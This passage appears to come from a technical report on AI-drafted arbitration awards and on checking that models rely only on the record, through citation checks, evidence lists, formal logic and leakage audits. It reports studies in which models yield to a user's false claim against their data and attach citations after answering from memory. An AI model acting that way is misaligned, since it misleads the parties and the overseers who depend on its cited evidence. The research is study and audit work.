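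Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, measured the information lost by masking transcripts of company calls. The calls took place after the end of GPT-4o-mini's training data, so the model could hardly have relied on memory of the outcomes. The model estimated from each transcript how likely the company's credit rating was to be cut. Estimates from the original transcripts predicted the actual cuts better than estimates from masked ones. The masked estimates added no significant predictive power to the original ones.

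They give the example of a company that announces 10,000 layoffs. This is a sign of deeper trouble at a failing retailer but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. After masking, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees". Wu, Yang and colleagues tested masking everything except one type of detail. Keeping the numbers, or the names of companies and people, recovered much more of the original estimate than keeping places did.

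They also asked the model to quote its evidence on ten risk factors. About 41% of the loss came from cases where masking removed the evidence or led the model to a different passage. The other 59% came from cases where the model quoted the same passage but judged the risk differently.

For a closed record, only part of this is a loss. If the transcript shows that the retailer is failing, a model should use that information, and masking does harm by hiding it. But if the model knows about the retailer's troubles only from training, masking works as intended by removing outside knowledge, even though the estimate gets worse. The experiment does not separate these two cases, because it measures how well the estimates predict, not where the information came from. Masking numbers is a clearer loss, since the numbers were in the document.

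Masking can change results without making them worse. In *Epistemic Blinding* (2026), hiding names changed 16% of a model's top 20 choices of cancer drug targets, but the model still found the same number of targets that scientists had already validated. Hiding names also changed 35% of a top-20 ranking of shares. In both cases, seeing the names had led the model to favour famous entities over obscure ones with strong data. An arbitrator would have reason to worry about the same bias if only one party were a household name.

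Before relying on a masked file, an operator can give it to the model in a separate conversation and ask which port it describes. A correct answer means the masking has failed. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that it worked because, as Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out, a model that cannot name a company may still draw on what it remembers about the industry and the period. Someone also has to check that the masked file still contains the evidence. The parties are well placed to do that, since each would notice if the software had hidden a detail its case depended on.

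## Checking citations and individual reasoning steps against the record

The parties can check that a masked file still contains their evidence, but they also need to know whether the award is based on it. A citation after each finding is the usual way to show this. Software can check the citations against the file, regardless of which model wrote the draft or how the operator tried to exclude outside knowledge.

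### Checking an award claim by claim

Suppose the draft award in the conflict variant contains the sentence "The port closed for 2 days, so the contract excuses 2 days and the supplier is liable for the other 3." A checker processes this sentence in three steps.

1. A language model splits the sentence into claims that can each be true or false separately. Here they are the length of the closure, the number of excused days and the number of days for which the supplier is liable. Each claim has to make sense alone, so the first becomes "the port of delivery closed for 2 days in this storm".
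2. Software looks up the passage that the draft cites for each claim. A citation to a document that does not exist fails at this point.
3. Another model decides whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim.

The third step needs a standard of proof. In *VeriTrail* (2025), a system for checking text against its sources, the standard is whether a careful reader would naturally infer the whole claim from the passage without making assumptions or using outside information. The passage need not state the claim explicitly, but a weak hint isn't enough. By this standard, a notice that the port closed on January 3 and 4 supports "2 days", but the buyer's complaint that the ship "sat outside a closed port" does not. The checking model can itself rely on outside knowledge, which is the error it is meant to detect. GPT-4o did this when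 it marked down an answer about toothache that followed the passage.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, trace the approach to Rashkin and colleagues, who defined the standard "attributable to identified sources" for text that a named source supports. Bohnet and colleagues then automated the judgment with an entailment model, and in 2023 Gao and colleagues published ALCE, a benchmark whose citation format has become the usual one. Researchers commonly report two figures, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe roughly as follows:

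citation precision = correct citations / all citations

citation recall = correctly cited statements / all statements

If an award makes 10 factual statements and has 12 citations, of which 9 are correct and support 8 of the statements, its citation precision is 75% and its recall is 80%. Wallat and colleagues point out that trivial citations can distort such averages. A draft that cites the contract every time it names the port will have high precision even if it gives no source for how long the port was closed.

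Evidence closure is a stricter requirement, because a single unsupported claim is enough to fail it. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Time and Space*, define it for personal assistants that answer questions from a user's messages, photographs and bank records. They split an answer A into claims c₁ to cₙ and write supp(cᵢ) for the set of passages cited for claim cᵢ. Citation coverage is the share of claims with at least one citation:

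κ(A) = |{i : supp(cᵢ) ≠ ∅}| / n

An answer is evidence-closed if every factual claim has at least one cited passage and the passages cited for each claim jointly entail it. Full coverage (κ = 1) is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an answer to be evidence-closed.

The word "jointly" is needed because no document in the late delivery case states that the supplier is liable for 3 days. That follows only from the contract, the receipt and the notice together, so the award must cite all three. The system's own intermediate notes do not count as evidence, so an arbitration tool could not cite its summary of the notice in place of the notice itself. If a claim fails the check, the assistant must abstain or ask the user. Cheng and colleagues have specified the checker but not built it, and they expect any checker to make errors.

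### How often the checkers are wrong

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, measured those errors on a long report about 25 varied subjects. For about 60% of its claims, they altered the claim or gave it a misleading source. One altered claim called the Taylor series a finite sum but cited a textbook page that defines it as an infinite one. Six models proposed labels for the resulting 624 claim-citation pairs, and a human reviewer confirmed or corrected every label. The source supported the claim in 18.4% of the pairs.

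Eight current models then judged the pairs. Their F1 scores for factual support ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. F1 is high only if a model accepts most of the sound citations and few of the others. A checker that scored 0.75 and erred equally often in each direction would wrongly reject about 29 of the 115 sound citations and wrongly accept about 29 of the 509 bad ones. An ordinary award would contain far fewer bad citations than this deliberately difficult report.

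Real checkers err more in one direction than the other, towards either leniency or strictness. Leung and colleagues found that models with similar F1 scores differed considerably in leniency. An operator choosing a checker for awards would want to know which way it errs, because a lenient one lets unsupported facts through and a strict one makes the arbitrator recheck sound findings. After enough false alarms, the arbitrator may stop checking the findings it flags.

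Having several checkers vote does not solve the problem. On the 115 factual questions that divided the six labelling models, each model agreed with the human reviewer only 43% to 67% of the time. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) argues that a jury merely averages its members' different thresholds, and that only comparison with reliable labels can show which threshold is right. But labels can be uncertain too, and *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports an evaluation across 14 benchmarks in which ambiguous labels substantially changed the ranking of the checkers.

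### Errors in the steps before the conclusion

An award can reach a supported conclusion through an unsupported step. In *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) examined individual reasoning steps. They told ten models to answer questions using only the supplied texts and to cite them at each step. Two of the four question sets require linking facts from several Wikipedia passages, and the other two come from logic sections of entrance and civil service exams.

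To find out what kinds of error occur, Pham and colleagues had a model criticise individual steps in its own words. Software grouped more than 30,000 criticisms into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged into eight categories. They got the same eight categories when they repeated the process with a different model as critic. The first four in the table are errors of inference, and the last four are errors about what the documents say. The port examples are new.

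| Category | Error | Example in the late delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed reasoning | Turns a logical or causal relation around | Infers that the port must have closed because the ship was late |
| Wrong argument reading | Mistakes what a text argues | Takes a claim that the buyer quotes in order to reject it as the buyer's own |
| Rule violation | Ignores a stated condition | Excuses days on which a different port closed |
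| Overreaching claim | Concludes more than the text allows | Turns "may have closed for longer" into "closed for longer" |
| Groundedness violation | Has no basis in the texts | Gives 6 days when no document states a length |
| Contradiction | Opposes an explicit statement | Finds that the port stayed open, despite the notice |
| Confusion | Attaches a fact to the wrong thing | Uses the closure dates of another terminal |
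| Evidence neglect | Treats available information as missing | Finds the closure unproven although the notice is in the file |

Leakage mostly falls under groundedness violations, which include facts from outside knowledge, inventions, and unsupported guesses. These violations made up 46% of the errors about documents.

Four people, working in two pairs, labelled the test set of 2,044 steps from 437 reasoning traces. Both members of a pair labelled each step independently, and a fifth person settled their disagreements. Agreement on whether a step was faithful to the texts was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The researchers chose traces on which automatic judges had disagreed, so errors are probably more common in this set than in ordinary use.

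Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. One question was about the main international airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team is based. Qwen3.5-27B wrote that his club was in Bromma, a district of Stockholm, and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda. No passage described Bromma, so the annotators marked the step as unfaithful. In the port example, a step that treats the North Quay as part of the port of delivery without support in the record would be unfaithful for the same reason.

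Not all of the 49.5% involves outside knowledge. In another trace, a model misread a legal principle about fraud, noticed in the next step that the seller had not known of the defect, and corrected itself. Pham and colleagues do not report what share involves outside knowledge, but the figure still means that a correct outcome is poor evidence of sound reasoning, at least in difficult cases like these.

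Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at detecting unfaithful steps, with an F1 of 81 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.4 with 79. They scored 72 and 58 respectively at naming the category of error. A list of the eight error categories helped even when the task was only to detect errors. Gemma-4-31B scored 77.5 with the list and 68.8 without it. An operator could therefore improve a checker by describing the errors to look for. Further training on 6,915 automatically labelled traces raised the small Qwen3-8B's score from 50 to 71.

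The Stockholm trace also shows a weakness of judging steps one by one. The annotators accepted the final step, which repeated that the club is based in Stockholm and cited two passages. Their label is defensible because one passage calls another club a "Stockholm rival", but a reviewer who saw only that step could not tell that the model had relied on background knowledge about Bromma.

Pham and colleagues distinguish faithfulness to the supplied texts, which corresponds closely to support, from faithfulness to the model's actual process, which corresponds closely to dependence. GRACE measures only support.

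### Labelling both source and truth

A closed record requires labelling each claim for where it came from as well as whether it is right, though checks often cover only the second. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, used both labels to test models that describe a neighbourhood from a brief, a short data sheet listing figures such as population, building density and nearby shops.

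An invented answer about central Paris illustrates the four possible labels. Perez calls its statement that 8,440 people live in the area brief-true, because the brief gives the same figure. The claim that there are over 90 restaurants is brief-false, because the brief lists 79. The answer correctly places the area in the Marais, which the brief does not name, so this is recall. The claim that there are three metro stations is a hallucination, because the brief does not mention transport and nothing supports the number.

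Perez allowed the models to use general knowledge on points the brief didn't cover, so recall was acceptable. On a closed record, recall about the matter in dispute is leakage. Under Perez's rules, a true 6-day figure from the press would count as recall in the silence variant of the late delivery. In the conflict variant it would count as a hallucination, because outside claims that contradict the brief are labeled that way even if they are true. In the agreement variant it would be brief-true, because the test is whether the claim could have come from the brief, and the brief includes a 6-day notice.

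The benchmark also tested whether models would keep to the brief when the user contradicted it. After two ordinary questions, the user praised an area of Chicago for its supermarkets, although the brief listed none. Llama-3.1-8B had correctly said twice that there were none, then accepted the user's claim in eight of ten runs. Across 16 configurations of open-weight models, the average score for resisting the false statement was 65% of the maximum in Chicago, 43% in Paris and 14% in Hanoi. Results depended more on model family than on size.

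In the Hanoi example, the user said that hardly anyone lived in the commercial old quarter. The brief gave a density of about 40,500 residents per square kilometre, but also warned that resident counts in commercial districts can be very low. Most models treated the warning as evidence for the user's claim. A model could make a similar mistake in an arbitration if the supplier's lawyer asserts a long closure and the notice says its dates are "subject to revision". It could cite the notice in support of the lawyer's version, and a checker that looks only for related words might accept the citation.

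Perez had Claude Fable 5.1 label the answers, then compared its labels with a human's on a sample of 2,203 claims. The two agreed on 85%. In the most common type of disagreement, 88 of 330 cases, the human attributed a general statement such as "convenience stores offer limited fresh produce" to the brief, while the model attributed it to outside knowledge. As with general expertise in arbitration, interpreting the evidence is hard to distinguish from adding to it, even with a written guide.

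### Citations that the model adds afterwards

Wallat and colleagues distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful only if the document was also among those supplied and had a causal effect on the statement. For example, a model that knows Berlin is the capital of Germany, and has a document that says so, may take the answer from the document. It may also produce the same output by answering from memory and then looking for a document that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation.

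In the agreement variant, a model might write the 6-day figure from memory and then cite the port notice. The checker would correctly find that the notice entails a 6-day closure. Precision and recall would be perfect, and the award would be evidence-closed, although the notice had no influence on the figure. Some tools are designed to write an answer first and then search for supporting documents. Asking a model to cite as it writes makes it possible for the source to influence the answer but does not guarantee that it will.

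Wallat and colleagues tested whether citations follow the meaning of a document or only its words. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights trained to answer from documents. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, added it to a document the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again. When the phrase reappeared, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

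*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted phrase. Asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. When the researchers added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the summary instead, although the article was still available. Planting caused 9% to 15% of citations to move to a relevant but previously uncited passage on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on web pages.

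The control casts doubt on figures like the 55%, because a document that the model already cites for something else will tend to appear in the new answer anyway. In Khan and Bhuyan's version, when they counted a citation anywhere in the answer, the document was cited in every case without any planted words. They also tested three search agents that had been trained further from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully, and one did slightly worse. The test was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

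A moved citation is weaker evidence about the answer than about the citation, because the model may well have used the Heath Ledger article and then attached the wrong number. Abbas and colleagues tested whether answers depended on the supplied passages by altering dates and other figures in them. Six models with 0.5 to 15 billion weights still gave the original figure, from memory, in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases with a clear result. The four largest models attached a citation to 89–100% of these remembered claims, about as often as to claims taken from the passages, so a reader could learn almost nothing from the presence of a citation about where a claim came from.

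Abbas and colleagues then ran entailment models on the claims, and these did no better than chance at separating remembered claims from the others. They explain that a model answering from memory chooses a citation that agrees with its answer. This explains well why checks fail in the agreement variant, but it does not fit their own test, because they had removed the original figure from every passage and the cited passage could not agree. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 remembered claims cited a passage containing the claimed figure, but the entailment model still gave them a higher average score than the claims that followed the text.

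In the conflict variant, a program that searched the cited notice for the number 6 would have caught the error that these models missed. The large models that Leung and colleagues tested might also catch it, since Abbas and colleagues used much smaller, specialised ones. In the agreement variant, a better checker would not help, because the text it compares is correct.

### Quoting first, then deciding

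An obvious way to stop a model from answering first and finding a citation later is to make it extract the evidence first. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a question-answering system for research papers, returns only passages copied from the documents, or an empty list if nothing is relevant. An award cannot consist of quotations alone, because it has to interpret its evidence, but the facts it relies on can be given entirely as quotations.

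*BatteryLake* (2026), which collects data on battery ageing, requires the model either to report each value with its source and a verbatim quotation, or to abstain. The quotation must occur in the source and entail the value. Under this rule, the entry for the port would be "length of closure: 2 days", followed by the sentence from the notice, or "not stated" if there is no notice.

Software can check exactly whether a quotation occurs in a document. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), every quotation was verbatim in 60% to 73% of cases, depending on the version tested. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a pipeline that extracted facts about plants and animals. Of its 5.4 million quotations, 90% matched the source word for word, and nearly half of the failures came from a section that the check did not search. But a quotation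 that matches the source may not support the claim it is cited for. The quotation about the prank website React 365 was real and would have passed, although it had no bearing on the claim about vegans.

When a model extracts evidence first, its memory can also influence which entries it selects, just as it can influence a search, so a list of accurate entries could still favour the supplier.

A stricter design fixes the list of evidence and gives the deciding model nothing else. In principle this suits a closed record, since both parties could inspect everything the decision was allowed to rest on. *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) tested the design on a different task, choosing the better of two answers to a question. In the ordinary version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 read both answers and chose. In the structured version, the model also wrote down criteria and evidence but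 could still see the answers. In the locked version, the model listed the evidence without choosing, then chose in a second call that gave it only the list. In a fourth version, the model assessed the two answers separately before comparing the assessments.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human preferences, ordinary | 75.3% | 75.8% |
| Agreement, structured | 76.0% | 75.6% |
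| Agreement, locked | 71.7% | 70.0% |
| Choice changed when the answers swapped places, ordinary | 10.9% | 8.3% |
| Choice changed when the answers swapped places, locked | 18.9% | 15.9% |

Writing down the evidence did not hurt performance, but replacing the original texts with the list did, on all three datasets. In a further analysis, Claude's explanations identified the humans' decisive criterion 65% of the time in the locked version, compared with 73% in the ordinary version. Singh attributes the loss to the summary dropping distinctions that the second call cannot recover, but the experiment changed several things at once and cannot prove this. Singh advises keeping the list for review, but letting the final judge see the sources too and allowing corrections to the list.

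Agreement with people's preferences does not establish correctness, and a port closure is easier to list than the merits of an essay. Still, an extractor can drop a contract's qualifications, such as a clause excusing closures only if the supplier gave notice of them. A sensible way to apply Singh's advice to an award would be to send the list to both parties for comment, let the model consult the complete file when it decides, and require a new entry for any fact it adds. This would preserve the parties' chance to object, though the model would still rely on its weights both to make the list and to decide.

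### Translating the record into formal logic

In another design, the language model translates the documents into a formal language, and a solver, a conventional program that applies fixed rules, works out what follows. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) surveys such translation into first-order logic, a formal language for stating facts and rules about objects. It reports that adding this step can outperform asking a model directly to solve logical problems with many steps.

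A simplified translation of the late delivery might be:

late = 5 (from the receipt)

closed = 2 (from the notice)

excused = min(late, closed) (from the contract)

liable = late − excused

The solver returns 3. It uses only the premises it is given, so no outside fact can enter at this stage. Each premise is on its own line, where a party can compare it with its source document.

But the language model writes the premises. If it wrongly wrote closed = 6, a check against the notice would catch the error. It could also add a rule that looks like part of the contract's meaning, such as "a port counts as closed until the queue of ships has cleared", and the solver would apply it. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a work on mathematics, notes that a proof program's acceptance of a formal text does not show that the translation captured the underlying ideas. A solver likewise checks what follows from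 the premises but cannot check where they came from.

Background premises are often unavoidable. The solver cannot connect the North Quay in the receipt with the port in the notice until someone adds the premise that the quay is part of the port. Formal translation makes this assumption explicit, and the parties can then agree to it or dispute it, provided that someone marks it as having no source in the file.

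In the silence variant there is no notice, so the solver can derive neither that the port closed for 2 days nor that it didn't. Ordinary first-order logic does not treat an unproven statement as false, so the software around the solver would have to detect that the length of the closure is undetermined and apply the burden of proof as a separate rule, setting the excused days to zero. If the translator had supplied a length of 6 days, the length would count as determined and the rule would never apply.

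## Detecting leakage in a single decision

After the arbitrator signs an award, a party may want to know whether knowledge from outside the record influenced it. The losing party usually has only the award and the record to examine. An arbitration provider can also put new questions to the model that drafted the award, and someone who holds the model's weights can also examine its activations.

The examples below are three variants of a late delivery. In each, the award excuses all 5 days of lateness because "the port closed for 6 days", and the 6 came from press reports in the drafting model's training text. The auditor has to discover that source.

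### Comparing the award with the record

With the text alone, the auditor can list every specific fact in the award and look for each one in the record. LaPaglia's lawyers did this by hand when they objected to statements about Roblox and Sony in the Valve award. The method exposes the 6 days in the conflict and silence variants, but not in the agreement variant.

A figure can be legitimate even if no document in the record contains it. An award that makes the supplier liable for 3 days, for example, can derive that number from the receipt, the notice and the contract. *CiteEval* (2025), a method for evaluating citations, allows for this by sorting sentences according to whether they restate the question, have support in the supplied documents, follow from earlier sentences of the answer, or rest only on the model's own knowledge. But a conclusion that follows from an earlier sentence can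 be wrong if that sentence is wrong. The auditor can see the problem with "The contract therefore excuses the whole delay" only by tracing it back to the 6 days.

Searching the file for the number can also miss a leak, because a 6 may appear there for another reason, such as a crane repair that took 6 days. An entailment checker, which tests whether a passage supports a claim, would be less likely to make this mistake, though it makes others. An unsupported figure does not always come from training, since the model may have invented it or the arbitrator may have added it from memory. The source may not matter to the losing party, because a decisive finding without evidence is a defect either way.

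The auditor can also check when each fact became public. A fact that became public after the parties' last submissions cannot have come from the record. This is the main test for forecasts made as of a past date, but it does not help with the port, because the press reports appeared long before the arbitration.

### Weighting leaked claims by their influence

In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) combine dating each claim with measuring how much it matters. They designed their measure, the Shapley-weighted decision-critical leakage rate (Shapley-DCLR), for forecasts.

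A language model first splits the written reasons for a forecast into single claims and assigns each to one of nine classes. The table gives an invented example of each class for a forecaster who must predict, the day before the storm, how long the port will stay closed.

| Class | Kind of claim | Example | Does it count as leaked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Timeless definition | "Draught is a ship's depth below the waterline" | No |
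| C1 | Stable attribute | "The port has two terminals" | No |
| C2 | State at a certain time | "Traffic was heavy that autumn" | Depends on the date |
| C3 | Measured quantity | "The port handled 900 ships last year" | Depends on the date |
| C4 | Comparison | "It is busier than the next port" | Depends on the date |
| C5 | Event | "The port bought a crane in May" | Depends on the date |
| C6 | Publication | "A newspaper warned of a severe storm" | Depends on the date |
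| C7 | The outcome to predict | "The port closed for 6 days" | Yes |
| C8 | Consequence of the outcome | "Ships queued after it reopened" | Yes |

A claim that fits several classes is assigned to the one that ranks highest in a fixed order, with C7 and C8 at the top. For classes C2 to C6, a model judges whether the date given for the claim is plausible. If it is not, software searches the web for the earliest reliable source. A vague date counts as the last day of its period, so "2023" becomes December 31, 2023. This makes the test stricter, and it will sometimes flag a claim that isn't leakage.

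The next step measures each claim's influence by rerunning the original model on different subsets of the claims and comparing its predictions. A claim's influence φ is its Shapley value, the average change in the prediction when the claim is added to those before it, taken over every possible order of the claims. The software tests every combination when there are eight claims or fewer, and a sample of at most 1,200 combinations when there are more.

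The leakage rate is then

Shapley-DCLR = Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

where ℓᵢ is 1 if claim i leaked and 0 if it did not. Suppose that three claims have influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that only the claim with 0.5 leaked. The rate is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 50%, although only a third of the claims leaked. The vertical bars, which remove minus signs, are necessary because a claim can push a prediction down. If the leaked claim had an influence of −0.5, the formula would still give 50%, but without the bars the denominator would be −0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.

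A decision can depend entirely on a leak even when the leakage rate is 50%. Suppose the model excuses the delay only if it has two claims, that the port closed for 6 days and that the contract excuses days of closure. Whichever claim is added second changes the decision, so averaged over both orders, each has half the influence. If only the closure claim leaked, the rate is 50%, although removing that claim would reverse the decision.

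In one real case, Qwen3.5-35B was asked whether regulators would sanction Elon Musk for a tweet about buying out Tesla, with a cutoff of September 1, 2018. It made seven claims. Three concerned events in August. Three more described a settlement with the regulator that the model dated to late August, but a search showed that it happened on September 29. The last claim revealed the outcome, that Musk paid a $20 million fine. The leakage rate was 46%. An auditor who trusted the model's own dates would have cleared three of the four leaked claims.

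Zhang, Chen and Stadie tested the measure on 827 questions about events after the training data of three models ended, so the models could not remember the answers. With only an instruction to respect the cutoff, the measured leakage rates were between 0.2% and 0.6%, which means there were few false alarms. On 1,942 older questions, the rates were 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. This comparison does not show how many leaks the method misses, because the method counts only what a model writes down. In Li and colleagues' tests, nearly all the traces left out later events, but the remembered outcomes still helped the models. Claude's 1.0% could reflect little leakage or leakage that did not appear in the text.

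A positive result does not show where a claim came from either. When the models could search the web for pages dated before the cutoff, the rates on the newer questions rose to between 16.7% and 18.5%. Those leaks came from the search results, because some pages had wrong dates or contained later edits. An auditor therefore has to check whether the drafting tool could search beyond the record.

The influence step could also be unreliable if the model remembers the outcome. The model keeps its weights during the reruns, so it may give the same prediction without seeing any claims. No claim then changes the prediction much, and the rate becomes a ratio of small, noisy numbers.

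To use the measure for a closed record, an auditor would replace the date check with a check of whether the record supports the claim. The "safe" classes would also need care, because a stable attribute such as "The North Quay belongs to the port of delivery" may be what the parties dispute. With the text alone, the auditor can still extract and check the claims and report the unweighted share that leaked, but measuring influence requires access to the model.

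### Asking the model without the record

An auditor with access to the model can run a closed-book test on the disputed fact. If the model answers that the port closed for 6 days, it could have supplied that figure from memory. In the silence variant, this is good evidence that the award's figure came from memory. In the agreement variant, it shows only that this was possible, since the model could also have taken the figure from the record.

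A wrong answer or a refusal is weaker evidence, because the model may recall the fact only when it reasons or when the question includes the right detail. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* asks for each fact in three formats and counts it as known if the model gives it in any of them. The auditor could do the same with reasoning switched on, and mention the storm and the terminal in some versions of the question.

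The questions should not mention 6 days, because the model might simply repeat that figure. Asking about an invented port in a similar storm is also useful. If the model gives about 6 days there too, its answer is probably an estimate based on general information about ports. That could still be a problem for the award, but the dispute would be about expertise rather than a leaked fact.

### Changing the record and running the model again

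The auditor can also give the model the same task with one part of the record removed or altered.

**Removing the notice.** If the new award still gives 6 days, the model did not need the notice to reach that figure. This is the most useful simple test in the agreement variant, because it can reveal a problem that comparing the award with the record would miss. It does not prove that the model ignored the notice the first time. The model may have read the figure there, and recalled it only when the notice was gone. The result still matters to the buyer, because it suggests that proving the notice a forgery would not have changed the award.

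The auditor also has to remove every other passage that gives the figure, such as a letter that quotes the notice. Otherwise the model may legitimately find the 6 days there.

**Changing the notice.** The auditor replaces the 6 in the notice with a smaller number and checks whether the award changes to match. The new number must be below 5, because the ship was 5 days late and anything higher would still excuse the whole delay. Changing it to 4 should make the supplier liable for 1 day. If the award still excuses all 5 days, the notice does not control the result. If it excuses only 4, the model follows the notice when it conflicts with the model's memory, as recent models nearly always do with plainly stated facts. The model may still have relied on memory when the two agreed.

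An inconsistent file can produce a false alarm. If the port's log still shows six days without ships, a careful model might have good reason to doubt a notice that gives four days.

**Changing the names.** The auditor replaces the port, ship and parties with invented names and shifts the dates, so that the model is less likely to recognise the case. If the 6 days disappear in the silence variant, the figure depended on the model recognising the port. In the agreement variant, the renamed notice still gives 6 days, so the award stays the same whether or not the model used its memory in the original run. Unfamiliar names can also make a model slightly less accurate, so a small change in the reasoning does not prove leakage.

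These tests work better together. In the agreement variant, the auditor can remove the notice and run the case once with the real port and once with an invented one. If the model gives 6 days only for the real port, it probably remembers the closure. If it gives 6 days for both, either something else in the file suggests the figure or the model is guessing.

### Measuring how much each passage matters

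In a file of thousands of documents, the auditor may not know which passages to remove. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effect of every sentence on a chosen statement. The software removes about half of the sentences at random and computes the probability that the model would write the original statement from the rest. It repeats this with other random selections, then fits a simple formula in which each sentence raises or lowers the probability by a fixed amount, which is that sentence's score.

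The method usually needs few runs because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Attribution therefore takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the answer, though the runs can be done in parallel. The auditor also needs the model's probabilities, which some providers do not return.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues list several ways the scores can mislead. If two letters repeat the notice, removing any one of the three documents changes little, so each may receive a low score. A statement that follows from an earlier part of the answer may also seem to have no source. For example, if the award has already said that the port closed for 6 days, the next sentence, which excuses the delay, depends more on that statement than on any document. The auditor should therefore score the sentence in which the figure first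 appears.

A supporting passage can also score low because the model already knows the fact. This may confuse an ordinary user, but to an auditor it is a warning sign of leakage. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested whether attribution scores can reveal this prior knowledge. The researchers trained three models on cybersecurity documents, then gave them texts that mixed passages from those documents with passages from others. They used four attribution methods, including ContextCite, to label each passage as already learned or new. The best result was 52%, where guessing would give 50%.

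Auditing a single finding is easier than the task those methods address, because a reader can see that the notice supports the 6 days. This rules out irrelevance as the explanation for a low score. The remaining explanations are that another document repeats the figure or that the model knows it from training, and searching the file can help rule out repetition.

More exact scores would not remove that ambiguity. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents a method for estimating the effect of removing each passage, with a proven limit on its error that earlier methods lack. But however precise the estimate, removing the notice from the prompt leaves the press reports' figure in the model's weights.

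The table shows what each test would find if the award's 6 days came from memory.

| Test | Conflict: notice gives 2 days | Silence: no notice | Agreement: notice gives 6 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the figure in the record | Finds the leak | Finds the leak | Misses it |
| Date the claim | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Closed-book question | Shows that the model knew the figure | Shows that the model knew the figure | Shows that the model knew the figure, but not that it used it |
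| Remove the notice | Award still gives 6 days | Nothing to remove | Award still gives 6 days, unless the model now abstains |
| Change the notice to 4 days | Award still gives 6 days | Nothing to change | Misses the leak if the model copies the 4 |
| Invent new names | Award changes to 2 days | Figure disappears | Misses it |
| Score each passage | Notice counts against the figure | No passage explains the figure | Notice has a low score |

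The entries for reruns describe what should happen if the model's memory works as expected, and a particular model may behave differently.

### Why a rerun is not the original decision

A rerun shows what a model tends to do with a file, but it can't show for certain what the model did when it drafted the award, because the software normally picks words with some randomness and the provider may have updated the model since.

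Repeated runs of the same agent can give very different answers. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran a forecasting agent five times on whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The forecasts averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and one was 28%. They differed partly because the agent searched for different things each time. A tool that reads a fixed file in full would probably vary less, but one that searches the file could vary in the same way.

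The auditor should therefore repeat each condition. If the model gives 6 days in 19 of 20 runs without the notice, it very probably did not need the notice in the original run either. If it gives 6 days in only 1 of 20, the original run was probably sound, but it may have been one of the rare runs that did not need the notice. Setting the randomness to zero makes the reruns more consistent but does not recreate an original run that used randomness.

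Passage scores avoid part of this problem because they measure the probability of the words in the actual award instead of producing a new award, but they still require the same version of the model.

### Reading the reasoning trace

If the operator kept the reasoning trace, the auditor can search it for facts that are not in the record. A sentence such as "I recall that this port closed for nearly a week" is direct evidence that the model was considering an outside fact. It doesn't prove that the fact influenced the award, since the model might have gone on to write "but the notice gives 2 days, so I must use that", which is what a closed record requires.

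In Murphy's April 2026 audit of a forecasting agent, the language model Grok 4.1 Fast checked the agent's saved search results and reasoning traces for information from after the forecast date. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, had already filtered the search results while the agent worked. Models from different developers are less likely to make the same mistakes.

The published error figures concern the search results. Grok judged that 341 of the 2,272 results contained later information, and Gemini's filter had caught 320 of them. The filter had also removed 577 of the 1,931 results that Grok considered clean, a false-positive rate of 30%. Grok flagged 1.5% of the results the agent saw, but these were spread over 14 of the 76 questions that used web search. The figures depend on Grok's judgments of Gemini's filtering, and no human checked the whole set.

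Both models made errors that an auditor of an award could also expect. Gemini removed a page about typical weather in Dijon because it mentioned June 2025, although the page did not report that month's actual weather. Grok flagged a page about the conflict in Ethiopia because a link on it had a later date. In the late-delivery case, a scan might flag "ports often reopen within a week" as a leaked fact about this closure. It might also make the opposite error and pass "the port evidently stayed shut past the weekend" as an inference when it came from the deciding model's memory.

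Murphy gives no error rate for the scan of the reasoning traces and warns that a trace without later facts cannot rule out leakage from the weights. Li and colleagues' results support the warning. A trace without later facts is therefore much weaker evidence against leakage than a reference to the press reports is for it.

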